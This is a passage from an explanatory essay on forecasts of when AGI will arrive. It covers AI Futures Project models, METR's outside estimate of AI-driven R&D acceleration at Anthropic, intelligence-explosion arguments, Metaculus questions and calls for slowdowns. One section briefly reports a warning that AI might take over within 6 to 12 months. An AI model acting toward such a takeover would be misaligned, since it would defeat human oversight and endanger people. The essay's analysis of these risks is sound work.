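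Lifland's reasons for expecting acceleration are plausible, but they don't show when it will start. He says the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the horizon an automated coder needs. He chose the shape mainly from his own judgment of how hard each jump would be, giving some weight to past data. He raised his probability of acceleration from 45% in the AI 2027 model to about 90% in the newer one.

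The forecast depends heavily on the assumed trend. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, replacing the accelerating trend with steady doubling pushed the forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Then shortening the doubling time to about four months brought it back to 2030.

Two further stages lead from an automated coder to AGI. The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. This speeds up as AI's research taste improves and slows down as new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings from December, each doubling of the speed-up to research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

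These later stages rest on less evidence than the first, and Kokotajlo also trusts them less. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if only the data existed. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made this their preferred method. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If programmers now work $u$ times as fast as they would without AI, and an automated coder corresponds to $U$ times as fast, the wait is

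$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. These estimates give a wait of $5\log_2 19$, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The date depends less on the required value than it does in forecasts based on time horizons. The full model implies a required speed-up of 32, which would add only three or four months.

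The present speed-up is harder to estimate. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. The formula gives May 2029 with a speed-up of 1.2 and September 2027 with a speed-up of 4.

Most of the evidence for the doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

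People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers thought AI was making them more productive, while it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but argue that this wouldn't distort the growth rate unless the exaggeration was growing. That holds if staff always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but their enthusiasm may well have grown as the tools improved, in which case part of the measured growth would come from increasing exaggeration.

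The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess a company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a guess five times too high delays the forecast by almost 11 months. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, such as higher margins or a larger share of computing power going to customers.

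Kokotajlo's settings gave nearly the same date by all three methods, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but the methods aren't fully independent, because the same person chose the settings and all three methods feed the same model of how effective compute grows. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but Lifland saw the simple speed-up model's results beforehand.

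### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland use their judgement to adjust the model's output before publishing a forecast. Lifland usually moves the date for the automated coder later, to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The table shows their adjusted medians. AGI here means TED-AI, the group's strict version of the term.

| | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
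|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (slightly stronger milestone) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

The forecast moved later in 2025 more because the model was corrected than because of news about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the December model put full automation of coding about five years later than the accelerating version of the AI 2027 model. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model hadn't properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added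 about another. Lifland's published forecast moved less because he already distrusted the old model and had set his own median more than a year after its output.

The reversal in April 2026 came mostly from new data. METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, and new models had kept pace with it, so both forecasters shortened their estimated doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. By August they had moved their dates earlier again, and Brendan Halstead had added his own forecast.

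| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Estimated chance after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | less than 10% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 36% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 34% to 49% |

Halstead's estimate comes from a straight line between his probabilities of 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lifland's estimate depends on how quickly his probability curve flattens after its median. All three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so an unconditional forecast would put more probability after 2030.

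In April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about one year after his median for the automated coder, and Lifland's was about three years after his. The same gaps would put Kokotajlo's August median for AGI in late 2028 and Lifland's in early 2033. These gaps may be slightly too short, because the August model also accounts for the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm is useful.

### How newspapers read the change

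The newspapers that mistook Kokotajlo's mode for his median treated 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, as his original median, although his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. AI Futures Project explains that some of them also attributed the date on the new model's website to him, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

Someone who made both mistakes and compared 2027 with Lifland's new AGI median of January 2035 would find a delay of about eight years, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved back by two to three years and Lifland's by about four. Over a longer period, both medians have mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

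### Metaculus

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, which combines them and scores them for accuracy. In January 2020 a user called Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited practice.

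A second question, about the "first general AI system", has much stricter requirements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money market, repeats the first requirement, a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer expert questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Because of the assembly task, this is partly a forecast about robotics, which the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI excludes.

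| Date | Median, weakly general AI | Median, first general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2026 value comes from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, and the latest values come from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026. By then, about 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 had answered the harder one.

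The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though forecasters became more optimistic about the time still to come. The median would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind, because the earliest dates had passed without a qualifying system. In August 2025 Metaculus showed a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. With linear interpolation between those points, about 36% of the probability fell before late July 2026. Rescaling the remaining probability to 100% gives a median of July 2029, which is 11 months later than the actual median.

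Some of the remaining wait may also be for someone to run the tests on a single system and publish the results, rather than for AI's abilities to improve. Companies have little reason to test their systems on an old video game.

The median forecast for the first general AI system moved by only about three months in 17 months. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median of October 2032 implies about a 61% chance that the system arrives after 2030. The same assumption gives 23% for weakly general AI. The 23% is probably too low, because in August 2025 the forecasters gave late dates more probability than this assumption implies. Manifold's copy of the question about the first general AI system showed an expected date of 2036, which is a mean rather than a median.

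### Comparing the methods

Sarma and colleagues set out the strengths and weaknesses of each approach in their RAND review.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of researchers | Respondents know the technology | Wording changes the answers by decades |
| Prediction platforms | Forecasts respond quickly to news | Questions need narrow tests, which probably makes dates earlier |
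| Models based on computing power | Every assumption is visible | Small changes to uncertain inputs can move the date by decades |
| Extrapolated trends | The data are observable | A trend can break, and a benchmark may not measure general ability |

Investment in AI can also be read as an implicit forecast, since companies wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year if they expected little from it. But there are good reasons not to rely on it. The companies that spend the most also publish some of the earliest dates, and a company may invest only because it fears what would happen if a competitor got there first.

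The forecasting methods share some of their evidence. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to what company researchers say, and forecasters on Metaculus can look at the same METR graph as everyone else. If that graph overstated progress, several methods would be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues think the general movement towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The agreement is still some evidence, but weaker than it would be if the methods were fully independent.

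The review warrants some care because language models drafted most of its text, and the RAND team says it had to correct drafts that conflated distinct concepts. The review's muddled definitions of HLMI and FAOL may be errors of this kind that the team missed.

### An official range to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official forecast. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, although its writers have full control of the text and the advisers don't endorse any policy. It presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

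- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it makes things up and needs close supervision.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer but still can't reliably learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works as independently as a remote employee.

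Only the last scenario would count as AGI under most definitions. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so having one AGI scenario out of four doesn't imply a 25% chance of AGI by 2030.

Their own extrapolation is already out of date. Using a doubling time of seven months, they projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at 80% success. By May 2026, three months after publication, the best model could already complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. Even if task length doubles only every seven months from there, it would reach a working month in September 2029. That would meet the third scenario's standard for software, though not necessarily for other professional work.

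To reach the fourth scenario, AI would probably have to speed up its own development a great deal. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI is to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose only to 18% assuming that AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so these forecasters didn't think even AI that capable would guarantee the acceleration that the earliest AGI dates depend on.

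## The forecasts of autumn 2026

The earliest forecast dates for AGI depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development. Until autumn 2026, nearly all the evidence for such a speedup came from AI companies. On 5 November METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published an outside estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Other forecasters thought the project had overreacted, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google give their view some support.

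### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In September, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, reviewed what might happen if AI took over AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They give one rough date, mid-2028, by which some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long AI research projects. They also take seriously the possibility of full automation of AI research within the next few years.

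Progress after full automation depends on a number they call $r$, the returns to research effort. Better AI amounts to a larger automated workforce, but good ideas also get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this, and slows if $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

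Several things could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the evidence on whether this would hold AI back is mixed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Some research tasks may also stay hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution to research hasn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but is probably getting close, and Cunningham and colleagues found roughly the same that month. The estimates of $r$ don't help predict when an explosion would start, because they only describe what follows once AI can do all of the research.

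### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

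The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable calculations give quite different results.

| Source of estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
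| METR, main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR's benchmark figure is higher than Anthropic's partly because METR included newer models that the public hasn't seen. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

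The 1.4 is the hardest figure to reconcile with the 2. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and a single average for the whole year would understate that.

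METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup, but it thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

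Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on the brain and now works at METR, had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. An AI's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Call these rates $g_T$ and $g_M$. If the total doubles while $g_T$ stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

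$$\frac{2(g_M+g_T)-g_T}{g_M}=2+\frac{g_T}{g_M}$$

This factor is 3 if compute and algorithms had been contributing equally, and 2.5 if compute had been contributing half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times as much work. Making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times as fast, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report.

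The match is less impressive than it looks, because squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula requires algorithms to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and researchers to work only about three times as fast.

Cotra shows that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She acknowledges how simple the extrapolation is. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

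### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The removed evidence is not decisive on its own, since much of it had several plausible readings and the team disagreed about what it meant.

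Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company about to sell shares also has other reasons to be careful about what it publishes. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but depends on the company's continued cooperation for access.

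METR's estimate appears to contradict Anthropic's public statements. In August Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Its September documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5, again without claiming a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the August document. The central estimate there was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

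The two positions are closer than they seem, because METR's best guess also implies that AI alone has not yet doubled Anthropic's pace. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Anthropic's safety policy sets a slightly different early-warning threshold. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold, while Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently" do so. METR suspects the earlier period might have been unusually slow, in which case Anthropic's wording may be more accurate.

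### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

In August the AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so each author's median is no later than the end of that year. For TED-AI, the project's strict version of AGI, their estimates of the chance of arrival before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

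They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They convert its figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the fastest in the group. They then use several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

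| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
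| Keep only the August model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't account for any further speed-up from AI, so their dates could easily be too late. But most of these methods depend on what is happening at Anthropic, and several use its employees' reports or its own measurements, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence for 2027.

The last method deserves particular caution. When a model gives something less than a 4% chance and it then seems to happen, either the model was wrong or the measurement was. Keeping only the simulations that match assumes that the measurement is right. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR would report an acceleration like this 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should give it only a 25% chance of being real. If she had never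 trusted the model and started at 20%, she should now be at 67%. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 4%.)

The simulations that match the present still rely on the model to predict what happens next, although the model has just failed to predict the present. When the forecasters added a second condition, that AI had made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly because of the urgency, that their modelling may contain errors, and that they couldn't settle on why the August model had been wrong. They think any errors are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions.

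They put the chance of TED-AI arriving between mid-November 2026 and the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%. As a rough estimate, continuing at the same monthly rate would leave about 21% for after 2030 at the low end of that range and about 2% at the high end. The real figures are probably higher, since a forecaster who saw 2028 and 2029 pass without TED-AI would start to suspect an obstacle. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that even an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

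### From AI research to every task

A superhuman AI researcher only has to do one kind of work. AI would have to overcome three more obstacles to reach HLMI, the milestone in the big surveys of AI researchers.

It would first have to reach TED-AI by matching the best experts at nearly all other cognitive work. Then it would need robots that outperform people at physical work, and finally it would have to do all of this more cheaply than people can.

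Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have overlooked the first of these hurdles. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but then became less comfortable with his conclusions. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but its report doesn't test whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. People who forecast late AGI dates often doubt that step, because they think AI will need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. They can therefore accept every number in the report without changing their forecasts much.

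Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI and reach TED-AI quickly. This could be true of work that a computer can check, because the AI can try thousands of approaches and keep what works. It is less plausible in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. They also think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for a similar outcome, in which AI keeps getting better at improving its own algorithms but not much better at other work in the economy.

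Each extra step lowers the probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of the superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If it arrives, she sees a 60% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028, and if that arrives too, a 30% chance of sufficiently good and cheap robots by the end of 2030. Her probability of HLMI by 2030 along this path is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11%. Slower paths would add a little. She would agree with the AI Futures Project's headline about 2027 and still expect HLMI after 2030.

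### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks in November, speaking for himself rather than the company. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

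Christiano's warning is about what AI might do, so it can't be entered directly in a table of AGI dates. AI could cause a disaster while still being poor at many jobs, although a takeover would presumably require something close to AGI. He also didn't say what probability he meant by "reasonable". Someone who saw a 15% chance of a takeover by late 2027 would have good reason to warn people, and could still have a median forecast for AGI after 2030. Mother Jones found that even the people most worried about extreme risks from AI usually think those risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

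Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz's summary. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes his reasoning, which starts from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had reportedly solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is unusually good at, in which someone enormously persistent can produce many fairly easy results that nobody had got round to.

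The comparison between mathematics and AI research is useful but incomplete, because ideas in AI research are harder to test. A model can check a step in a proof with very little computation, whereas testing an idea about how to train large models may tie up expensive computers for weeks. AI might have a thousand plausible ideas and be able to test only ten. Progress in AI research could therefore follow the same curve as progress in mathematics, but several years later.

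Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

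His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than it seems from the arguments around it. If his probability for 2027 is 40% and theirs is 60%, the two forecasts mostly overlap, and either could easily turn out to look right. The dispute about TED-AI and what comes after it matters more for the chance of AGI after 2030.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, makes the best-documented case against such early dates. He argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, that diminishing returns would require ever more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's report has since weakened the last argument, at least for Anthropic, but new data from OpenAI and Google have strengthened the first.

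OpenAI has published monthly success rates for its models on tasks of different lengths in its researchers' real work, and in November it updated them with a longer series and a revised method. Google has released similar data for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one in the company's own data because he allows for cases where a person set an ambiguous or impossible task or where the software the AI was using failed.

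Extending METR's time horizons with the latest capability scores gives a figure of nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

A constant gap of this size wouldn't matter much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the horizon on real tasks would be 20 months behind the horizon on the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

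Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours requires 9.3 doublings. The next table shows how long that would take.

| Doubling time | AI completes month-long research tasks 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 |
| 7 months | March 2032 |
| 12 months | early 2036 |

These dates probably overstate the delay. METR times its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. A task that takes an hour at OpenAI can therefore be much bigger than a one-hour task on METR's scale, and the AI Futures Project chose its requirements with METR's scale in mind. Researchers may also hand over messier tasks as the models improve, which would make the success rate rise slowly even if the models were getting better quickly. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't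 show a trend.

Naam and METR could both be right about the present. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, not by working alone. An assistant that fails at every hour-long task can still save a researcher half the day if it does the ten-minute tasks well. Naam measured something closer to independent work, which matters more for a superhuman AI researcher because it would have to replace people altogether. His data are a good reason to doubt that this will happen in 2027, but they are weaker evidence about the early 2030s.

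Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. He thinks much of the public record shows a company catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points to the compute researchers use for experiments, which is budgeted separately. If Anthropic got faster mostly by running more experiments, the acceleration could fade when it can no longer buy computers so quickly. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has published much less about its internal work than OpenAI has.

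### A poll of 103 researchers

The October poll that Playtech covered came from Cybernews, a computer security news site. Of its 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. That last range extends to October 2031, so between 47% and 66% of respondents put AGI before the end of 2030. The other 34% to 53% put it later, ruled it out or gave no date.

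This result is far more optimistic than those of the large surveys, but it's hard to interpret. With 103 people, the random error on the 66% is about nine percentage points either way, and that assumes a random sample of AI researchers. The latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI analysed 1,580 replies. If the share of enthusiasts in the poll's sample was twice that in the field, that could explain most of the difference.

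The 23 people who said AGI already existed probably had a definition in mind that is easy to meet. They can't have meant anything like the test used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for which the median expert's date is 2050. Each person gave a single date range with no probability, so we can't distinguish someone who is nearly certain of AGI by 2028 from someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not. The poll is decent evidence that some researchers think AGI already exists, but not of how many do.

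### Arriving after 2030 by choice

AGI could also arrive after 2030 because people decide to delay it. The AI Futures Project's conditional forecasts exclude this possibility, but it became less remote in the autumn. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

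METR saw no slowdown at Anthropic, but its work ended less than seven weeks after the essay, so seeing one would have been surprising. A company that keeps accelerating while asking everyone to slow down isn't necessarily insincere, because slowing down alone might let a competitor take the lead.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer delay. In it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments put it off until 2040. The delay is entirely political, not because AI proves harder to build than expected. The forecasters present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for.

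A forecaster who wants an unconditional date has to account for both the difficulty of building AGI and the chance that people choose to slow it down. Suppose she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows it down. She thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance, and that AGI would then have only a 25% chance by 2030. Her overall chance by 2030 is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 25%, or 63.5%, which leaves 36.5% for later. Difficulty accounts for 20 points of that, because she would give AGI a 20% chance of coming late even without a slowdown, and the possible slowdown adds the other 16.5 points.

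The slowdown needed to delay AGI past 2030 depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If it would arrive at the end of 2029 at the present pace, slowing down by about a quarter would be enough. If it would arrive in mid-2027, companies would have to work at less than a sixth of their present speed for four years, or stop altogether for about three and a half. A mild slowdown could therefore make a large difference if AGI would otherwise arrive around 2030, but would hardly help if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

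The chance of a slowdown is also harder to estimate than the technical trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extending graphs of technical progress, and that their methods either don't work for politics or give the wrong answer. An American president can change his mind within hours, and trends in computing power can't be used to predict that.

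## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Most AI forecasts that people can already check are about something narrower than AGI, such as a benchmark score, a contest or a company's revenue. Since 2022, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. Predictions of an early date for human-level AI have mostly failed.

### Public predictions since 1950

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each date into a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. Predictions that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away were especially common, made by about a third of the experts (21 of 62) and a slightly larger share of the non-experts (13 of 33).

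Predicting that AI will arrive in about 20 years is convenient for forecasters, because it makes their work seem relevant and they are unlikely to be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering of predictions around 20 years weak evidence that experts favour such dates. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

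Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had placed AI about as many years ahead as the rest did. One of the best-known failures is Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that machines would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. A 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade has since failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and read "expert authority" as "expert". An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in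 both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error.

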